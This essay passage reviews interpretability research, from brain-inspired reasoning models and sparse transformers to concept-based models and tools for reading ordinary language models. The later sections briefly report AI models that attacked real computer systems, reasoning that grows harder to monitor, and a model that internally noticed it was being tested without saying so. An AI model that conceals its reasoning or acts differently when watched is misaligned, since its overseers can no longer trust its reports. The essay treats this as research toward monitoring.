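HRM has only 27 million parameters and learned each kind of puzzle from about 1,000 examples, with no pretraining on text. Its designers reported scores of 55 percent on very hard Sudoku puzzles and 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1. They also compared it with a mouse's brain, where higher areas of the cortex have higher-dimensional activity than lower ones. Similarly, activity in HRM's high-level module spread over about 90 dimensions, compared with about 30 in its low-level module. This statistical resemblance doesn't show that the high-level module plans, or that the hierarchy is why the model solves puzzles.

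Knoop and Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, soon tested whether the hierarchy mattered. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025), they replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about five points of HRM. Most of HRM's gain came from an outer loop, in which the model feeds its current state back in and refines its answer. A single round of refinement added 13 points.

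Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, went further and dropped the high-level module. They moved its four layers to the low-level module, so the total depth stayed at eight. The simpler version did as well or slightly better, and finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same hardware. They also questioned another of the model's biological features, a training shortcut that sends gradients back through only the last step. They pointed out that diffusion models, which generate images, train in much the same way, so the shortcut isn't unique to brain-like designs.

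The Tiny Recursive Model, from Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025), removed even more of HRM's design. It has one two-layer network instead of two modules, has at most 7 million parameters, and is trained by backpropagating through the whole sequence of inner steps. It solved 87.4 percent of the hard Sudoku puzzles and 44.6 percent of ARC-AGI-1. With HRM's training shortcut, its Sudoku score fell to 56.5 percent, close to HRM's own. Using two separate networks instead of one lowered the score from 87.4 to 82.4 percent.

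Merging the two states into one also reduced the score, to 71.9 percent. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's explanation, which doesn't refer to the brain, one state holds the current answer and the other is working memory, and a model that has to keep both in a single state overwrites one with the other. This explanation is simpler than the one about slow plans and fast details, and it predicts what each state should contain.

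### What the two states do

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, tested the roles of the two states by intervening on them. On Sudoku, their findings fit the idea that z_H is the current answer. Setting z_H to zero lowered per-cell accuracy by 6.8 points at the first of sixteen steps and by 26 points at the last. When they copied z_H from one puzzle into another, the output shifted towards the first puzzle's digits. Freezing z_L had almost no effect.

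The roles changed on mazes, where swapping in z_L from another maze destroyed 43 to 56 percent of the valid routes from the fifth step onward. Swapping z_H did little until the last step, so the intermediate route was mainly in z_L. The model also formed most of its route in the first update, which doesn't look like making a plan and then filling in the details. Because a module's job depends on the task, the designer's label is a poor guide to what the module does.

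Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested whether the high-level state works more globally. They disturbed it at one cell of a maze and measured where the effects appeared within the same cycle. In HRM, 37 percent of the change stayed within one step along the route, compared with 2.6 percent expected by chance. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the figure was 58 percent. The high-level state wrote its information locally, which is close to the opposite of the original account, although later cycles could carry the information further.

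Rodrigues and Kang also looked for readable features inside the states. Simple classifiers trained on z_H predicted with about 88 percent accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. But removing the direction a classifier used hurt performance no more than removing a random direction. So the model didn't depend on the readable form of this information. The same could be true of the currency synapse in Dragon Hatchling, since the evidence for it is of the same kind.

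They then trained sparse autoencoders on HRM's activity and removed 50 features at a time, either the most active or a random selection. The table gives the change in score in percentage points. The score is accuracy per cell, except for mazes, where it is the share of valid routes. The last two rows are for models trained from scratch, one with HRM's shortcut and one with gradients through the whole sequence of steps.

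| Model and task | 50 most active features removed | 50 random features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Released HRM, Sudoku | −3.63 | −3.40 |
| Released HRM, mazes | −2.99 | −3.35 |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | +1.27 | +1.28 |
| Retrained with shortcut, Sudoku | −1.59 | −1.37 |
| Retrained with full gradients, Sudoku | −29.64 | −29.63 |

Removing the most active features did not consistently cause larger losses than removing random ones, and Rodrigues and Kang conclude that HRM spreads its computation widely. But they measured the losses against an untouched network, so the losses include any damage from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activity. If the copying caused most of the damage, that could explain the near-identical figures in the last row. A run through the autoencoder with no features removed would separate the damage caused by copying from the damage caused by removing features. Rodrigues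 and Kang also acknowledge that the most active features may not be the most influential. The experiment shows that a standard post hoc tool failed to find the mechanism, but it does not show that no compact mechanism exists.

HRM may not reason the way its designers describe. Ren and Liu argued in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) that it jumps between candidate solutions until one works. It can fail on a Sudoku with a single empty cell, because it doesn't reliably stay at a correct answer once it has one. That failure would be very odd for a model that plans and then fills in details. Rodrigues and Kang still see some value in the hierarchy, because researchers can alter its two states separately in experiments, though the researchers needed those experiments to learn what either state was for.

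### The Continuous Thought Machine

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, promised reasoning steps that people can watch. Darlow, Regan and colleagues presented its design in *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025). The network thinks about a fixed input for a number of internal steps called ticks. Each neuron has its own small network, which reads the neuron's recent inputs and decides its next output. The design then measures how far pairs of neurons are synchronised. Leaving out a trained factor that lets old activity fade, the measure for neurons i and j is

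S(i, j) = Σ zᵢ(t) · zⱼ(t)

summed over the ticks t so far, where z is a neuron's output. If two neurons both output 1, 0, 1 over three ticks, their score is 2. If the second outputs 0, 1, 0, the score is 0. The network uses these scores both to produce its answer and to direct its attention to parts of the input.

The best demonstration is a maze task, in which the network receives a picture of the maze and must output the whole route as a list of moves. Its attention, plotted on the picture at each tick, moves along the route from start to finish. This trace is part of the computation, unlike a picture from a separate decoder, because the attention weights determine which parts of the maze picture the network receives at each tick.

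The orderly trace may owe as much to the training curriculum as to synchronised neurons. For mazes, the training objective counted only the moves that the network already got right and the next few, so the network learned the route from the start outwards. HRM had no such curriculum and formed most of its route at once. Training the original network without the curriculum, and training an ordinary recurrent network with attention under the same curriculum, would help to separate the two effects.

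In a second task, the network received a row of 64 values, each +1 or −1, and had to determine for each position whether the number of −1s so far was odd or even. One trained copy moved its attention through the row from the beginning. Another moved its attention backwards and then produced the correct answers all at once. An observer who saw only the attention trace could have predicted that the second copy would answer late, which is a modest test of whether people can follow how the network works.

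The traces explain less on photographs. The network reached about 72 percent accuracy on ImageNet, well below the best image classifiers, and its attention moved over different parts of an object from tick to tick. A viewer can see that attention moved from a dog's ear to its nose, but not what information the network extracted from either. That information is in the synchronisation scores, which have no labels. Researchers could check the maze traces by blocking the network's view of one corridor at the tick when its attention arrives there. If the traces show the steps the network actually uses to solve the maze, the route should be correct up to that corridor and wrong from there onward.

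## What the record implies for frontier systems built to be interpretable

Frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, are mostly transformers, and nobody designed them to be readable. Developers could try to build one that is interpretable by design, but the networks described so far suggest a pessimistic argument with three premises:

- A part of a network need not learn the role that its name suggests.
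- Training rewards accuracy and not legibility, so nothing keeps a readable design readable.
- The networks that people have managed to read are small, and small networks reveal little about large ones.

If all three premises are true, labeling the parts of a large model and pointing to a readable small version gives no good reason to believe that the large one is readable. This does not mean that nobody can build a readable frontier model, and some of the premises are sounder than others.

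### Names and roles

Parts of these networks have often not done what their names suggest. Hinton expected capsules to build a different tree of parts for each image, but in the middle layers the routing hardly changed between images. In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the state its designers called high-level held the current answer in Sudoku but hardly mattered in mazes until the last step.

Some parts did learn their intended roles. The 2011 capsule network's position numbers tracked a digit's position, because the network could not have redrawn the shifted digit correctly otherwise. The 2017 capsule network was trained on the lengths of ten output vectors and the quality of a redrawn image, and a network could meet that objective without forming any tree of parts and wholes. A designer's label for a part is therefore a guess, and a good one only if the network would score worse in training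 whenever the part did some other job.

Even then, the model's answer may not depend on the part. A concept bottleneck model can name a bird's wing colour correctly while other information leaks through to the final answer. To test for this, designers have to alter the part and check whether the answer changes. They have to do so on the finished model, since further training can change what a part does.

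### Accuracy and legibility

Superposition is the popular explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, and it is also the main reason to expect training to make networks less readable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that this explanation is mostly wrong. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools.

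The best evidence in it concerns InceptionV1, an image network that early interpretability research relied on. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The share of easily interpretable neurons in that layer rose to between 99 and 100 percent. In smaller versions, one neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons would instead use the same neuron for unrelated things.

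Because size and data stayed the same, this is good evidence that changes made only to improve learning can also make a network easier to interpret. However, the evidence comes from one family of image networks, and what counts as easy to interpret is partly subjective.

The evidence from language models is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 percent of these halves have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models changed between the two estimates, and Cammarata warns that the share depends on what counts as a single job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to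 detect "diy" during training and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons (the experts). AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text is an easy alternative. Passages about Utah would be a harder one for a neuron that responds to Colorado. When the neurons were removed, simulating their strong activity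 from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name John both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in a prompt about who wrote one of the Gospels. Judged by its inputs alone, the neuron responds to unrelated subjects, and an automated description of those inputs didn't mention John.

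Readable neurons are not enough to make a large model readable, because the model uses so many of them. Tigges and colleagues silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in their model's expert blocks and found that prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent. The table gives the results for the four families of ordinary, dense models.

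| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed rose because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. Reading 286,000 neuron descriptions, enough to cover a single token, would take more than three days at one per second. Counting neurons doesn't test what they mean, and it overstates the work needed to answer a narrow question, since one behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons. But by Lipton's strict standard, which requires that a person can work through the whole calculation, these models become less transparent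 as they grow.

The second premise therefore contains two claims that should be judged separately. It now looks doubtful that training usually makes individual neurons unreadable, but it is still true that training does nothing to keep the whole computation short enough to follow. The doubt about the first claim also makes it harder to show that a design with readable parts is an improvement. Dragon Hatchling's currency synapse would be remarkable if ordinary neurons mixed many unrelated functions, but much less so if most of them also have one main function.

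### Small networks and large ones

The nineteen-neuron driving controller is readable largely because it has nineteen neurons, and Dragon Hatchling's currency synapse came from a model of about 38 million parameters. Neither result gives much reason to expect that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be readable. But if we can infer little about large networks from small ones, the failure of a small design is also weak evidence that a large version would fail, so the difference in scale is more a reason for uncertainty than for pessimism.

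Small experiments are more informative when they reveal a trend and its cause. Capsule networks became less accurate with more than three routing layers because their training makes inactive capsules stay inactive, which is a reason to expect worse results from a larger network of the same design. Predictive-coding networks also got worse with depth, until researchers found that the correction from the label was fading before it reached the first layers. Deep versions then trained almost as well as ordinary networks, so a bad trend may last only until someone finds its cause.

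### How much these networks can count against transparency

Most of the designs in this history were built for purposes other than interpretability, so one that turns out to be unreadable hasn't failed at what its designers set out to do. Sabour and colleagues wanted capsules to cope with new viewpoints and never called the network interpretable. Researchers pursue spiking networks mainly to save energy, and predictive coding largely as a theory of the brain. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model was an attempt to solve hard puzzles with little data.

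Readability was a central promise for only a few of these systems. The nineteen-neuron controller is readable in its last stage, but not in the convolutional network that feeds it. Active inference models are readable when a designer writes them by hand. Dragon Hatchling's designers haven't yet reported whether its readable synapses affect the output. Three cases with mixed results are too few to conclude that deliberate attempts at transparency fail. But the larger record shows that it is unsafe to infer readability from an orderly architecture diagram.

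Hardware and software may also have held some designs back. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut*, used capsule networks as their example. Matrix capsules need a convolution-like operation on small matrices instead of single numbers. Experts had tuned ordinary convolutions and large matrix multiplications to run very fast, but the standard software handled the new operation badly. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argued more generally that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't the better idea.

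This helps explain why so few people tried capsules at a large scale, but not the results at a fixed size. Routing lowered capsule networks' accuracy on affNIST, and faster chips would not have changed that. More efficient spikes also wouldn't make a spiking network easier to interpret.

The third objection is that the brain is hard to interpret, so a close imitation of it should be too. Its failure to be interpretable would then be no evidence against designs that pursue interpretability in other ways. This seems right. The record of brain-inspired networks has little bearing on models made of short rules or models with very few connections.

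### Neuroscience as a guide to safety

Mineault and colleagues think neuroscience has more to offer. Their roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), argues that humans are an attractive model for safe AI because they cope with conditions very different from their past experience, explore the world safely and can cooperate. It proposes several ways to use this:

- copying the brain's representations, information processing and architecture;
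- building robust senses and movement by imitating brain recordings and bodies;
- fine-tuning AI systems on brain data;
- using the methods of neuroscience to interpret AI systems;
- scaling up architectures inspired by human cognition.

Human robustness shows that robust perception is possible, but not which property of the brain produces it. The saturated networks of 2017 and spiking networks each copied a different property, and better attacks removed most or all of their apparent protection. Training a network to match recorded brain responses avoids having to guess the right property. It isn't yet known whether that match extends to unfamiliar inputs, where robustness matters most. Human cooperation is an even less certain model, since people also deceive and harm one another. According to the roadmap itself, intelligence drives progress when it comes with cooperation and safety mechanisms.

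Borrowing neuroscience's methods is a more promising route to transparency than copying the brain's architecture, because neuroscientists have long experience with a network that nobody designed to be understood. For example, global workspace theory holds that only a small part of what the brain processes is available for deliberate reasoning and for report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for a similar division in language models, using a new technique that finds the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point. According to the paper, models can report on, control and reason with a small set of their representations, while a much larger amount of processing is automatic. The models were ordinary ones, so this use of neuroscience doesn't require a brain-inspired design.

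### Models built to be read

Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model can't match the model completely, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. She also disputed the common belief that an interpretable model must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of past offences predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts.

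Anyone can apply such a list by hand, and on suitable data it loses little or no accuracy. Rudin's claim is strongest for tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age. Text has no such columns, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it, so the argument doesn't apply directly to language models.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make language models themselves more readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. They didn't assign roles to any of the parts in advance, which avoids the problem of misleading names.

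To measure legibility, the researchers wrote twenty simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with the rest of the network fixed at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, which showed that the circuit was also necessary.

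The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit for counting brackets is more instructive, because Gao and colleagues used it to predict the model's mistakes. It has to close a simple list with one bracket and a nested list with two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far.

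Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a simple list gives an average of 0.1 and a nested one 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its two brackets give an average of 0.05, so the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

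Gao and colleagues found this error in the complete model, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Barez and colleagues measure followability by whether an explanation helps people predict behaviour on new inputs. The circuit explanation did so for a failure that nobody had seen before. The case also shows that transparency is separate from reliability, because reading the circuit showed the researchers exactly how to fool the model without making it more robust.

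Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and spent about a working day on each. The four components they describe in the string circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The total for the bracket circuit is 283, not counting some parts left out of the simplified version, and they doubt that anyone could trace that circuit without knowing the task beforehand. Some neurons in the more complex circuits still served several functions.

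*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an explanation of their own, far more than in dense models, including the small pretrained model Pythia-70m. The study also counts the zeros as explained, which is correct but makes the total look better than it is. When 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, 99.9 percent count as explained even if none of the nonzero weights are. A single weight can also be part of many circuits and do something different in each.

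The main obstacle is the computation required. Gao and colleagues say that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. At that rate, matching a dense model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion. The hardware argument is stronger here than it was for capsules, because current chips are fastest at multiplying full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and that frontier models of this kind are infeasible.

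The largest models the researchers could keep readable had tens of millions of nonzero weights. Encouragingly, widening a network without adding nonzero weights improves both its ability and its legibility. They hope to build a readable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which kinds of circuit to look for in larger models.

Concept-based language models have reached a much larger scale. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The company says the model can trace any token it generates to the input, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining. The company describes its performance as "within range of models trained on 2–7× more data". If so, the penalty for readability is far smaller here than in the weight-sparse models.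 A direct test would compare the model with the same network trained on the same tokens without the concepts.

In a forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous commentator writes that the model's last internal state passes through a sparse autoencoder just before the model chooses its output, and that training aligns some of the autoencoder's features with labelled concepts. The commentator objects that training a model to display the right concepts could make it look interpretable even if those concepts don't affect its decisions.

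The objection would be decisive if the concepts were only a display. If the output has to pass through them, they do affect it, but a feature labelled "finance" may also carry other information, a known problem with concept bottlenecks. Researchers could test for this by switching off that feature and comparing the effect with that of switching off random features. Even a perfect result would explain only the last step. A user would learn that the model wrote a sentence because the concept of finance was active, but not why it became active, which depends on all the earlier layers, and these are as hard to interpret as in any other model. Guide Labs' headline claims describe what users can trace and control, which is useful, but they don't measure how much better people can predict the model's behaviour.

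### Reading ordinary models instead

The alternative is to keep the ordinary transformer and improve the tools for reading it after training, but complete explanation has proved hard this way too. In a 2024 forum post, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq pointed out how much the sparse autoencoders of the time left out. When the activity at a single point in a language model was replaced with the autoencoder's copy, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. That loss is close to the loss of efficiency from weight sparsity. However, a poor autoencoder spoils only the explanation and leaves the model itself working as well as before, whereas weight sparsity makes the model less efficient for everyone who uses it.

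Two leading teams have since stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions would directly help make AI safe. In 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar move at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

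One of Lindsey's reasons is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models have misbehaved, such as when they attacked real computer systems. Another is that a model's written reasoning, which anyone can read without special tools, is becoming a less reliable record of how it reaches an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the brain-inspired reasoning models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and BDH-CQ, do their intermediate work in lists of numbers, so a frontier system built like them would have no written reasoning to read.

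Tools that translate internal activity into words could replace part of that record. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other is trained to recover the activations from that text alone. If the text omits something important, the recovered activations are wrong, so training favours informative descriptions.

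Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly rewards faithful explanations. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, in which a sentence doesn't mean what a person would take it to mean. The capsule network's decoder had a similar weakness, because it tended to draw a sensible picture whatever had activated the capsule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with independent methods. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but didn't mention it. Lindsey writes that the growing gap between what models think and what they write makes it more urgent to improve, test and use monitors that inspect internal activity directly.

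Ordinary neurons can also be useful without any extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide it rather than remove it.

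Unlike interpretable designs, these tools work on models that people already use, which is a large practical advantage. To make up for this, an interpretable design has to offer something more, such as a complete explanation or one that provably determines the output. So far, only small models come close to that.

The two approaches can also be combined. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations, called bridges, between the two at every layer. They then changed a readable part of the sparse model and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. Altering the part that records the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second change, meant to make the dense model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest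 training a sparse partner for a frontier model on a narrow but important subject, such as deception, which would take far less compute than making the whole model sparse. Both experiments used four-layer models and behaviours as simple as punctuation, so it is unclear whether a bridge would still carry the right changes for something as complex as deception.
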